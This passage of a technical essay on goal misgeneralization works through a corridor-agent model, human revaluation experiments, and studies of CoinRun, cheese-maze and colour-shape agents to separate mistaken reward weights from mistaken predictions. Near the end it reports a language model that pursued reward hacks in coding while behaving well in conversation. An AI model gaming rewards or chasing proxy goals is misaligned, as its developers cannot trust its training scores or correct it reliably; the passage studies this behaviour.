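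## Telling wrong reward weights from wrong predictions

Wrong reward weights and wrong predictions can each make the corridor agent walk away from the coin in exactly the same way. A designer who watches it may therefore conclude that the weights are wrong when the predictions are, and in that case new weights will not help.

### Two agents with the same behaviour

So far, the agent has experienced both layouts. Suppose instead that it has the correct weights but learned ψ only with the coin at the wall, and that its predictions ignore the coin's position. When the coin moves to cell 1, this agent still expects to find it on the right. The table compares this agent, from cell 3, with two agents that have correct predictions but wrong weights.

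| Agent | Predicted features, left | Predicted features, right | Weights | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong weights, wall only | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong weights, mostly wall | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.72 |

All three move right and receive no reward. The first two assign the same values from every starting cell in both layouts, so observing their choices would never tell them apart.

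Each agent has a regret of 0.9. For the agent with wrong predictions, all of this regret is competence gap, because by its own weights it should have gone left. Yet it doesn't look incompetent, because it walks straight to one end. The statistical test of Langosco and colleagues would presumably classify it as goal-directed, since the test checks whether behaviour fits some reward and doesn't locate the error.

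### Five tests

To tell wrong reward weights from wrong predictions, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. In the tests below, the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1. The agent with wrong weights uses the weights (0.2, 0.8).

| Test | Wrong weights | Wrong predictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the coin alone once, with ψ frozen | Turns left | Still goes right | One reliable reward label |
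| Pay only for a ball at the end opposite the coin | Goes right and gets the ball | Goes left and misses it | A third feature, with experience of it |
| Lower the wall weight to −0.5 | Turns left | Still goes right | A penalty, preferably at several sizes |
| Add 14 cells on the way to the wall | Turns left | Still goes right | A changed environment and time to explore it |
| Read out features and rewards separately | Features right, rewards wrong | Features wrong, rewards right | Access to the agent's internals |

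In the first test, the agent steps from cell 2 onto the coin and receives a reward of 1. The agent with wrong weights had predicted 0.2. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both the training data and this new label perfectly, and with them going left is worth 0.9 and going right 0. The agent with wrong predictions had already predicted a reward of 1 for that step, so the label changes nothing. An agent with both faults would predict the wrong reward and would still go right after its weights were corrected.

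An agent that has stored only "always right" may also fail to turn left, even if its predictions for that policy are accurate.

Features that change during training are another confound. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a deep agent that learns its features and reward weights together, by reducing the error in predicted reward and the error in reconstructing the state from the features, and trains ψ separately. Such an agent could fit the new label by changing the coin's features from (1, 0) to (1, 1), because the old weights would then predict a reward of 1. The frozen ψ would still predict the old features, so the agent would still go right, and the experimenter would wrongly blame its predictions. Reducing the reconstruction error discourages this change but may not prevent it, so the experimenter should freeze the features as well as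 ψ.

Errors in the predictions can also change the weights, depending on how the agent learns them. The corridor agent fits its weights to immediate rewards, whereas Russek and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the weights until the product of predictions and weights matches the long-run value. They chose it because it gives usable values even while the predictions are unfinished, but for the same reason the weights can change to compensate for errors in ψ. Suppose the agent with wrong predictions steps from cell 4 to the wall and finds no coin. If it fits its weights to immediate rewards, they stay at (1, 0), which correctly predicts 0 for the wall alone. But the agent expected a value of 1 from that step, so temporal-difference learning would lower both weights equally, towards (0.5, −0.5), although the coin is worth as much as before.

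In the second test, the experimenter sets the weights directly to value only the ball, so no fitting is needed. The ball was in cell 1 during training and is now in cell 5. An agent that ignores the move goes to cell 1. The test requires moving the ball, because both agents would find it if it always stayed in cell 1. Success with the ball would not prove that an agent's predictions about the coin are also right.

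The size of the penalty matters in the third test. The agent with wrong weights turns left as soon as its wall weight falls below 0.2, the weight of the coin. The agent with wrong predictions predicts a coin worth 1 at the wall, so it turns left only when the wall weight falls below −1. A penalty of −2 would therefore make both agents turn left, and the agent with wrong predictions would pick up the coin by luck, since it predicted nothing there.

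A penalty can also fail because the agent has no prediction for what is being penalized. In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) modelled a long-standing habit, such as going to a pub after work, as a chain of ten states. Each state carried only a prediction of reaching the goal, and that prediction no longer updated. A punishment added in a state just after the goal was ineffective.

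The fourth test uses the switching rule from earlier. With 14 extra cells, the wall is 16 steps away and worth 0.165 to the agent with wrong weights, so it turns toward the coin, which is still worth 0.18. The agent with wrong predictions values the long walk at 0.206 and the short one at 0, so it goes right. Before the test, both agents must walk the new stretch from cell 3, stopping short of the wall so that neither learns anything new about the coin. If they explored only part of the stretch, their predictions from cell 3 would be out of date, and the agent with wrong weights would also go right. An agent whose coin weight is zero or negative would never turn toward the coin, however long the route to the wall.

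The last test compares the predicted features with those the agent actually encounters on a walk, and the predicted reward for each feature with its true reward. This is the most direct test, but the experimenter must know what each feature means. If an agent has learned its own features, there may be no single correct answer about whether the error is in the predictions or the weights, because for any invertible matrix A, the predictions Aᵀψ and the weights A⁻¹w give the same values as ψ and w.

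The behavioural tests also assume that the agent acts on its estimated values. Many agents instead have a critic, which estimates values, and a separate actor, which chooses actions. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* reports simulations in which a reward and a punishment swapped places. When only the actor used the successor representation, the agent reached the new reward fewer than 20 times within the step limit in 148 of 500 runs. This never happened when only the critic used it. An agent's actor may therefore make it slow to change its behaviour, even if a label has already corrected its values.

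### Revaluation studies

Psychologists face the same problem with people, whose predictions they cannot freeze. In a revaluation study, participants first learn which choice at a starting point leads to the most reward. They next experience a change in a later part of the task, without passing through the start, and then return to the start and choose again. Because they have never gone from the start into the changed part, they can adjust their choice only by combining what they already knew with what they have just learned.

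Reward revaluation changes the rewards in the end states, and transition revaluation changes the links between the middle and end states. A successor representation adapts at once to the new rewards but not to the new links. In policy revaluation, a large new reward appears in a place that the person had learned to avoid. The links are the same, but the stored predictions are based on the person's old choices, so they include almost no visits to that place.

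Russek and colleagues' simulations, whose first two tests were described earlier, show how the result depends on the way an agent obtains its predictions.

| Method | Reward | Transition | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, which stores only values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation learned from experience | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation recomputed from one-step links | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
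| Successor representation with enough replay | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Planning from one-step links and rewards | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In Russek and colleagues' policy test, the agent learned to reach a reward from two starting points and then discovered a larger reward elsewhere. An agent that recomputed its predictions for each decision still went to the smaller reward, because it computed them for its old policy. An agent that used replay went to the larger one. It drew 10,000 remembered steps at random and updated its predictions as if it had taken the best action after each one, given the new rewards. With too little replay, it could pass only the reward test. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let a failing method pass, so a clear failure reflects the method and not just how fast it learns.

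#### The experiments of Momennejad and colleagues

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) ran the first experiments designed to detect a successor representation in human choices. In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. They watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence, after the researchers had swapped either the rewards or the links between the second and third pictures, and rated the starting pictures again. In four control games, the researchers changed nothing.

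Changing the rewards and changing the links should each reverse the preference by the same amount. People adjusted more after a change in rewards than after a change in links (t(57) = 2.89). But they still adjusted far more after a change in links than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05), and a successor representation alone cannot explain that. They took longest to respond after a change in links, perhaps because they were planning more.

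The difference might also arise if people plan in all the games but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding policy revaluation, which changes only rewards. The researchers recruited 115 people to move through the rooms of a castle, and excluded 27 who had not learned the task. The odds that a person changed the first choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The odds did not differ significantly between transition and policy revaluation. If slow learning of links were the whole explanation, people should have done as well after policy revaluation as after reward revaluation. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning.

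#### Planning, habit and memory

Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, point out that an older account, in which people mix planning with habit, fits much of the result. People did well above chance after both kinds of change but well short of perfectly, as expected if they sometimes planned and sometimes relied on habit. But a simple mixture cannot easily explain why performance differed between changes to rewards and changes to links, because planning handles both and habit handles neither. The case for a successor representation in the first experiment therefore rests on this difference, which Giallanza and colleagues call subtle but significant.

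They also propose an explanation of that difference that doesn't need a stored table of future visits. Their model records each event in memory as a stimulus, a context and an outcome. The context is a running blend of recent stimuli and recalled contexts. To judge a stimulus, the model averages the outcomes of past events, giving more weight to those with a similar stimulus and context. In simulations, this reproduced the effects of both kinds of revaluation. So the pattern is evidence for something that behaves like a successor representation in this task, but memory for single events might also produce it.

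#### Policy revaluation in a larger study

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants looked for drinks in a virtual bar or cash in a virtual apartment, each with ten states. After 24 learning trials, they spent nine trials in the later states, where something had changed, and then made five test choices from the starting state, without feedback.

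Low-risk drinkers in the apartment task adapted well to new rewards. After a change in links, they switched no more often than in the control condition, where switching was a mistake. These two results alone would suggest a purer successor representation than the one Momennejad and colleagues found, but participants also did about as well in policy revaluation as in reward revaluation, which a successor representation tied to their learned choices cannot explain.

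Musial and colleagues consider two explanations for their result. People may have stored predictions for a policy of choosing at random. Such predictions include visits to every part of the environment, so they remain useful wherever a new reward appears. The first four learning trials might have encouraged people to store them by forcing participants to take each path once. Alternatively, people may have planned, but learned rewards faster than links. Musial and colleagues' result is compatible with this second explanation, but Momennejad and colleagues' policy result counted against it.

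Response times give some support to the first explanation. Low-risk drinkers in the apartment responded fastest after a change in links, averaging 529 milliseconds, compared with 576 after a change in rewards. Someone who had to plan a new route should not be faster. The statistical fits also modestly favoured random-policy predictions. On a measure where lower is better, the best random-policy model scored 125.8 across all participants, and the best planning model 130.9. Both included habit, which improved the models' average score by about 25 points and so affected the fit much more than the choice between planning and stored predictions. The researchers had not specified these models in advance, and they say the data do not clearly separate the two.

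They had expected high-risk drinkers to rely more on a successor representation, but found no difference. They also found no clear sign of the rigid, goal-only predictions that Shimomura and colleagues proposed. Both groups did seem to rely somewhat more on habit in the bar. A person's mix of methods can evidently change with the setting, so a diagnosis made in one setting may not hold in another.

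### When exploration looks like a goal

Predictions can also differ between two agents that have never received a reward. In latent learning, an animal that has explored a maze without reward later learns the way to food faster than one new to the maze. How much faster depends on how it explored. In one water-maze experiment, rats that had practised reaching the wrong platform were at first slower to find the right one than rats new to the maze, but soon became faster.

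In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) simulated such experiments with a deep successor-feature agent in an open 10 × 10 grid and in a maze of 14 T-shaped units. The agent explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with a reward at a fixed place. It learned faster if the exploration trials had ended at that place than if they had ended elsewhere or run for a fixed time. In the grid with images as input, an agent whose exploration trials had ended at the wrong place did worse in the first rewarded trials than one that had not explored.

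To find the cause, Menezes and colleagues multiplied the predictions from each kind of exploration by the same, correct reward function. This is the second test above, with the weights set by hand. The agent that had explored towards the future reward gave higher values to cells far from it, so the difference came from the predictions. A comparison agent that learned values from replayed experience, without successor features, did not show these effects of exploration.

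The agent's behaviour changed slightly even before it received any reward. Its learned weights were close to zero but not exactly zero, and because it predicted many visits to the place where trials ended, it began to go there a little more often. An observer might have taken this for a preference. Part of the effect may come from the researchers' choice to replay extra steps from the end point to itself whenever trials ended at a fixed place. Without some self-update of this kind, the agents failed to master the task.

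Researchers may be able to infer some of people's predictions without asking them to make choices. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* uses response times to infer what people expect next. It compares two ways of learning long-range predictions: chaining one-step outcomes, or updating all recently visited states at once. Both eventually produce the same predictions, but they make different errors during learning. An error measured early in learning may therefore disappear with more experience.

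### Labels for weights, experience for predictions

The agent with wrong weights could still go to the wall after walking the corridor a thousand times without rewards, because those walks do not affect its weights. A thousand labels for the coin could also fail to change where the agent with wrong predictions goes, since its weights already fit all of them.

The second agent needs experience of the new layout. From the steps 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, it can learn that walking left from cell 3 leads to features of (0.9, 0). That only makes left as good as right, because the agent still expects the coin at the wall too, so it must also visit the wall and find no coin there. Its state must also include the coin's position. Otherwise it will average over the layouts, and if it sees each one half the time, it will predict a coin feature of 0.45 in both directions and have no reason to prefer either.

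The agent doesn't need new experience if it has already recorded the relevant steps, because it can replay them, as in Russek and colleagues' simulations. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports evidence from a reward revaluation task with 24 participants that people do something similar.

An ordinary rewarded walk gives the agent a reward label and new experience at the same time. It can help correct either the reward weights or the predictions, but if the agent then behaves correctly, the designer can't tell which was wrong. A designer who wants to know should supply the two separately, starting with the label, because giving a single reward for the coin usually takes less work than a new round of exploration.

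## Checking the model against trained networks

The agents discussed here are mostly ordinary deep networks that turn images into actions, and none was built with successor features. The results therefore test whether the corridor's arithmetic also describes agents that do not use it.

### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always beside the end wall. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it. The corridor model predicts this if the end of the level received more credit than the coin, which would happen if the wall were the larger feature.

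The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares helped more. The model predicts that any nonzero share will help if training lasts long enough, because separating examples determine the weights. It doesn't predict that 2% would be enough, because that depends on how quickly the network learns from rare examples.

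The CoinRun experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so the agent discounts distant rewards very little. Under the switching rule, an agent 50 steps nearer to the coin than to the wall still prefers the wall if the wall's credit is just over 5% greater than the coin's. A slightly larger fitted weight on the wall could therefore produce an agent that almost always runs to the end.

But such an agent should also jump over coins in its path, since collecting one ended every training episode. It would then collect fewer coins than an agent that can't see them. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents collected a visible coin more often than an agent touches an invisible one by accident. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar small difference. Perhaps the agents had not learned that the coin ended the episode. The coin and the wall always occurred together in training, so the data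 did not determine whether the agents would predict this, just as they did not determine the reward weights. In the model, the corridor agent avoids this problem only because it has experienced both layouts.

In a second environment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner, as the model predicts. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the corner and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 cells. Agents generalized better as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

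Regression on immediate rewards does not predict this. When the region is five cells wide, the cheese is usually not in the corner cell, and the agent crosses many cells near the corner without receiving a reward. Examples that separate the reward from the corner are therefore common, so the fitted weight on the corner should soon approach zero.

The mismatch probably arose because the agents learned from returns as well as immediate rewards. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if the return that follows is higher than expected. Heading for the top right usually brought the agent closer to the cheese, so training would reinforce that movement even though the corner itself gave no reward.

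### Colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The model predicts such a preference whenever colour gets more credit than shape, but it doesn't predict which will get more unless the sizes of the features are known.

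In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to look for the cause of the misgeneralization. They noticed that shrinking the original images to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The original agent may therefore have chosen the gem in some mazes because it couldn't see the line.

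They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the test line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem.

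The linear model can explain most of this if its features match the agent's input. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Line shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, the training goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow gem | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green line | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gem and the red line both have the red feature, so an agent prefers the gem if its weight on green is greater than its weight on the line shape. It prefers the gem to the green line if its weight on red is greater than its weight on the line shape. An agent that relies mainly on green, with a small weight on shape, will choose the gem over the red line and the green line over the gem, so it will seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other. An agent that relies mainly on red will choose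 the gem over the green line but hardly distinguish the gem from the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek reached a similar explanation from their data. With black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred the red line as preferred the green one, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the gem over the red line. The model predicts this relationship because both preferences increase with the weight on green, but the researchers had expected a stronger one.

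The minimum-norm solution gives every agent the same weights, so it does not explain why the agents differed. Each random seed sets different starting weights, which could explain the differences. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A preference found in one network may therefore disappear after retraining with another seed.

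### Keys, chests and a permeable wall

In the keys-and-chests task, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

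Fitting weights to immediate rewards does not predict any of this. If the features are (key collected, chest opened), collecting a key gives the example (1, 0) with reward 0, and opening a chest gives (0, 1) with a positive reward. The two events happen at different times, so the data determine both weights, and the weight on keys is exactly 0. An agent with these weights and accurate predictions would collect only the keys it could use.

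The agent may have hoarded keys because its predictions were wrong. In training, a key nearly always led to an open chest. If a chest typically opened two steps after the agent picked up a key, the chest entry of ψ at pickup would be 0.81 with γ = 0.9. An agent that ignored the number of chests left would still predict 0.81 when no chests were left, so it would hoard keys even if it valued only chests. Under the corridor model, this hoarding would count as a competence gap.

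The agent may instead have come to value keys themselves, because the return after collecting one was high. This could happen if the weights were learned by temporal-difference learning, which fits them to long-run value. The observed behaviour does not show which explanation is right. Langosco and colleagues describe collecting keys as the agent's learned objective, and suggest that it may have learned this objective because keys give more frequent feedback than chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult to define a proxy reward for their version of the task, so they counted the keys each agent carried. At most three chests were within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent gave too much priority to collecting them.

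A result from CoinRun fits the model least well. The agent's actor and critic share an image-processing network. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the critic's weights would be close to (0, 1), with nearly all the weight on the wall.

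The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on the critic's values should have stopped there, or returned after passing through. Instead, the actor kept moving right and went through every time it reached the wall (n = 114). It behaved as if moving right were the goal, so no single w describes both the actor and the critic.

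A successor-feature agent's actions can't disagree with its value estimates, because it chooses actions by computing those estimates as ψ · w. In PPO, the critic only guides the actor's training, and nothing forces the two to generalize in the same way. In CoinRun, almost every useful action moved the agent to the right, so training could have reinforced that movement directly. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

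### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's maze experiments are the most detailed test of the linear model. Each of their 298 agents trained for three million steps on one goal object, such as a red cross, and many then trained for another three million on a second. Some training mazes also contained a distractor object that had no effect on the reward. The agents went through 190 different training pipelines, or sequences of goals and distractors.

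Brown and Young tested each agent on 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had pursued in training. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. They first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

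#### The update as a minimum-norm fit

Brown and Young then predicted each agent's preferences from its training history, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by a vector w of ten numbers. The value of an object with features φ is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a "saliency matrix" that all the agents share. If the agent's only alternative is to reach nothing, it reaches the object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Simulated training adjusts w to increase this probability plus a bonus for randomness, whose size is τ. The gradient of this objective is

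(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

This always lies along the direction Sᵀφ, and it is zero when v = 1/τ. Training therefore moves w along one line until the goal has the value 1/τ. If x = Sᵀφ, the final weights are

w_new = w + (1/τ − x · w) · x/‖x‖²

This is the projection mentioned earlier, onto the hyperplane of weight vectors that give the goal a value of 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so the target value is 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time.

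For weights that start at zero, the formula becomes

w_new = (1/τ) · x/‖x‖²

This is the minimum-norm solution for one example with features x and reward 1/τ. The corridor is the special case where 1/τ = 1 and S leaves the coin feature unchanged but multiplies the wall feature by k. This gives x = (1, k) and the corridor's weights, w = (1, k)/(1 + k²). The saliency matrix therefore has the same effect as unequal feature magnitudes, and the diagonal entries of SSᵀ are the squared magnitudes.

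In the fitted matrix, the diagonal entries were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. The off-diagonal entries represent overlap between features, so training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. The corridor model has no such overlap.

The following table shows how much each feature contributes to an object's value, calculated using the projection formula with the fitted matrix, starting from zero. A contribution of 1 equals the full value of a training goal.

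| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The trained agents' behavior was largely consistent with these numbers. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to other red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The last two rows reproduce the effects of training order described earlier. The diamond keeps nearly all its value through a second stage that does not involve it, and the cross has a much lower value if it comes second.

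Brown and Young fitted the matrix S to these agents, so the fitting itself accounts for some of the agreement. They also fitted S to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict outcomes for agents trained in two. The average error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a prediction that gave every outcome the same probability. The minimum-norm account therefore has some predictive power for training sequences not used in the fit.

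#### How linear the values are

Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices. Across all agents, predicting equal probabilities gave an error of 0.368. Giving each agent a separate score for every object reduced the error to 0.092, the lowest possible for a model based on such scores. When each object's score had to be the sum of its feature values, the lowest possible error was 0.125. Summed feature values can therefore achieve about 88% of the improvement over equal probabilities that separate scores can.

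The full method reduced the error to 0.151, which was 79% of the possible improvement, using 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents. It identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, but this fell to 79% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

The evidence against interactions between features is weaker than the overall ranking suggests. The model with interactions had a higher error than the full linear model, but it was also restricted to a diagonal S, which excludes overlap. A linear model with the same restriction had an error of 0.177, compared with 0.161 with interactions. On the choice between the two objects alone, the order was reversed. Colour and shape may therefore interact in some of these networks.

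The experiments also don't test the switching rule, because Brown and Young recorded only how often an agent reached each object first, averaged over random positions. They used one training algorithm and at most two stages of training, and they note that goals in other settings may not separate into features as easily. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, which matters more given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Brown and Young suggest that the many similar pipelines partly compensate for this, but they made the two-stage agents by further training copies of the single-stage agents, so the effects of an unusual first-stage seed would carry over into several pipelines.

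In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result from 2022. The linear model allows either result, since its prediction depends on feature magnitudes. The difference may come from how the images were drawn. In the 2022 mazes, the line was often invisible to the agent, and its yellow colour appeared in two channels. Brown and Young drew each object on a grid of 16 × 16 pixels and kept red, green and blue in one channel each. Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the same objects from one environment to the other.

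### Looking for the goal inside a network

If goals and skills are separate parts of a network, a researcher should be able to change the goal without damaging the skills. Mini and colleagues came close to doing this in the cheese-maze network described earlier, where eleven channels tracked the cheese's position.

Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a large positive value often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. The agent needed no further training and could still find its way through the maze. But it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to redirect to places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels instead of one raised the typical probability of each step towards the target only from 0.647 to 0.695.

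The signal moved in the experiment represents where the cheese is. In the corridor model, the coin's position is part of the state, and an agent with fixed weights also changes direction if it receives a false coin position. The experiment therefore shows that the network has a separable, movable representation of the goal's location, but not that it stores the worth of cheese, which w represents, in a separate place.

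Another set of edits seems closer to changing w. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it in 100 mazes made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding it had no effect, although a greater weight on cheese should make the agent more likely to go there, unless it was already certain to go. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner by changing the maze so that its highest reachable point on the right was further up. Adding this vector attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not reduce the attraction.

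Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese at that place, which is again a change to the perceived state. However, adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both changes at once.

#### Distance and context

The same study tested whether features of a maze could predict the agent's choice. It used 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be correct 71.4% of the time. A regression using three distances was correct 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

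Discounting is a poor explanation for this network's switches between goals, although it can make an agent with fixed weights switch as distances change. The network was trained with γ = 0.999, so 20 extra steps reduce the value of a goal by only 2%, and 100 extra steps reduce it by less than 10%. Ordinary differences in distance would change the agent's choice only if the cheese and the corner had almost equal credits.

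The switching rule also gives the distance to the corner as much influence as the distance to the cheese. In single-variable regressions, the decision square's distance to the cheese improved predictions but its distance to the corner did not, whether distance was measured in steps or in a straight line. Together with the separate effect of straight-line distance to the cheese, this suggests that nearby cheese attracts the agent more strongly than it would if the agent had fixed weights and made correct predictions. Most of these patterns also appeared in more than a dozen networks trained with cheese regions of other sizes.

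#### Later studies

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that receives its goal as an input and is attracted to states whose internal representation resembles the goal's. The researchers gave a patch of states in one room the same representation as the goal, and the agent often detoured into the patch even when it went on to reach the true goal. This intervention resembles changing the features φ while keeping w fixed. But the design already separates the goal from the rest of the agent, so the experiment gives little evidence that ordinary training produces such a separation.

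*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Editing the agent's internal state made it form and carry out a different, worse plan. The edits in effect made the agent represent certain squares as ones it would never step on, or never push a box off. In the corridor model, this corresponds to changing the route while leaving the value of the destination the same.

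*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found plans that affect what the agent does, but directly identifying a model's goal to correct goal misgeneralization remained a hope for future work. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) points out that earlier studies of games, including the cheese-maze study, mostly identified what networks represent and did not explain the algorithm that uses those representations.

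*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence from a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. The study used probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this information. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next action. Again, the probes found the location of the goal but did not measure its worth.

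### One set of weights or many habits

One interpretation of these results is that a trained agent's goals and capabilities are separable. The movable cheese signal supports this interpretation, as do agents that navigate well towards the wrong object. Brown and Young's results support the more specific claim that a short list of weights can summarize an agent's preferences, because their model's error stopped falling once w had eight entries.

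Shard theory, by contrast, compares training AI systems with how people learn during their lives, and predicts that both produce many desires that become active in particular situations. The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with the shard theory researcher Quintin Pope, contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Supporters of the second picture often cite animals, which seek food, rest and mates without having reproductive success as a single overall goal. An animal that could clone itself would probably not give up its other desires to do so.

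In the corridor model, shard theory would mean that w depends on the state. The derivation of ψ · w would then fail, because it requires w to be the same at every step so that w can be moved outside the sum. A designer could restore fixed weights by adding features, such as "cheese nearby" and "cheese far away", with a separate weight for each. But with a separate feature for every situation, fixed weights could describe almost any behaviour and would predict nothing about new situations. The model is therefore better judged by how well a small set of features predicts behaviour. A small set predicts behaviour well in Brown and Young's mazes and less well in the cheese maze.

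*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes sparse motivations, which an agent always has but can act on only in some situations, from context-dependent motivations, which it has only in some situations. Fixed weights can represent a sparse motivation as a feature that rarely occurs. An agent that ignores distant cheese is hard to classify, because it may value cheese only when it's close, or it may always value cheese but fail to detect it from far away.

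The same essay argues that a collection of context-dependent motivations can earn as much reward in training as a single coherent goal, so high training scores don't show which of the two an agent has. As an example, it describes a language model that pursued reward hacks when writing code but behaved well in conversation. The essay also gives a reason to expect more general motivations as training becomes more varied: an agent with only narrow habits lacks one that fits an unfamiliar training environment, and training then strengthens whatever broader motivation leads to the right action. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one motivation for each would be enough.

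Neither behavioural nor internal measurements can easily settle the dispute. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures of goal-directedness give strange results in some cases and cannot be computed in others, and that it is hard to define what counts as a goal when measuring a network's internals. The CoinRun agent illustrates the difficulty, since a researcher would infer one goal from its actions and another from its value estimates.

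The two views predict different effects from corrective training. If an agent has one set of weights, rewarding only the coin in one setting should change its choices everywhere. If its goals depend on context, the same reward may correct it only in similar settings. An experimenter could test this by training the cheese-maze network further with cheese away from the corner but always close to the decision square, then checking whether it also becomes more likely to go to distant cheese.
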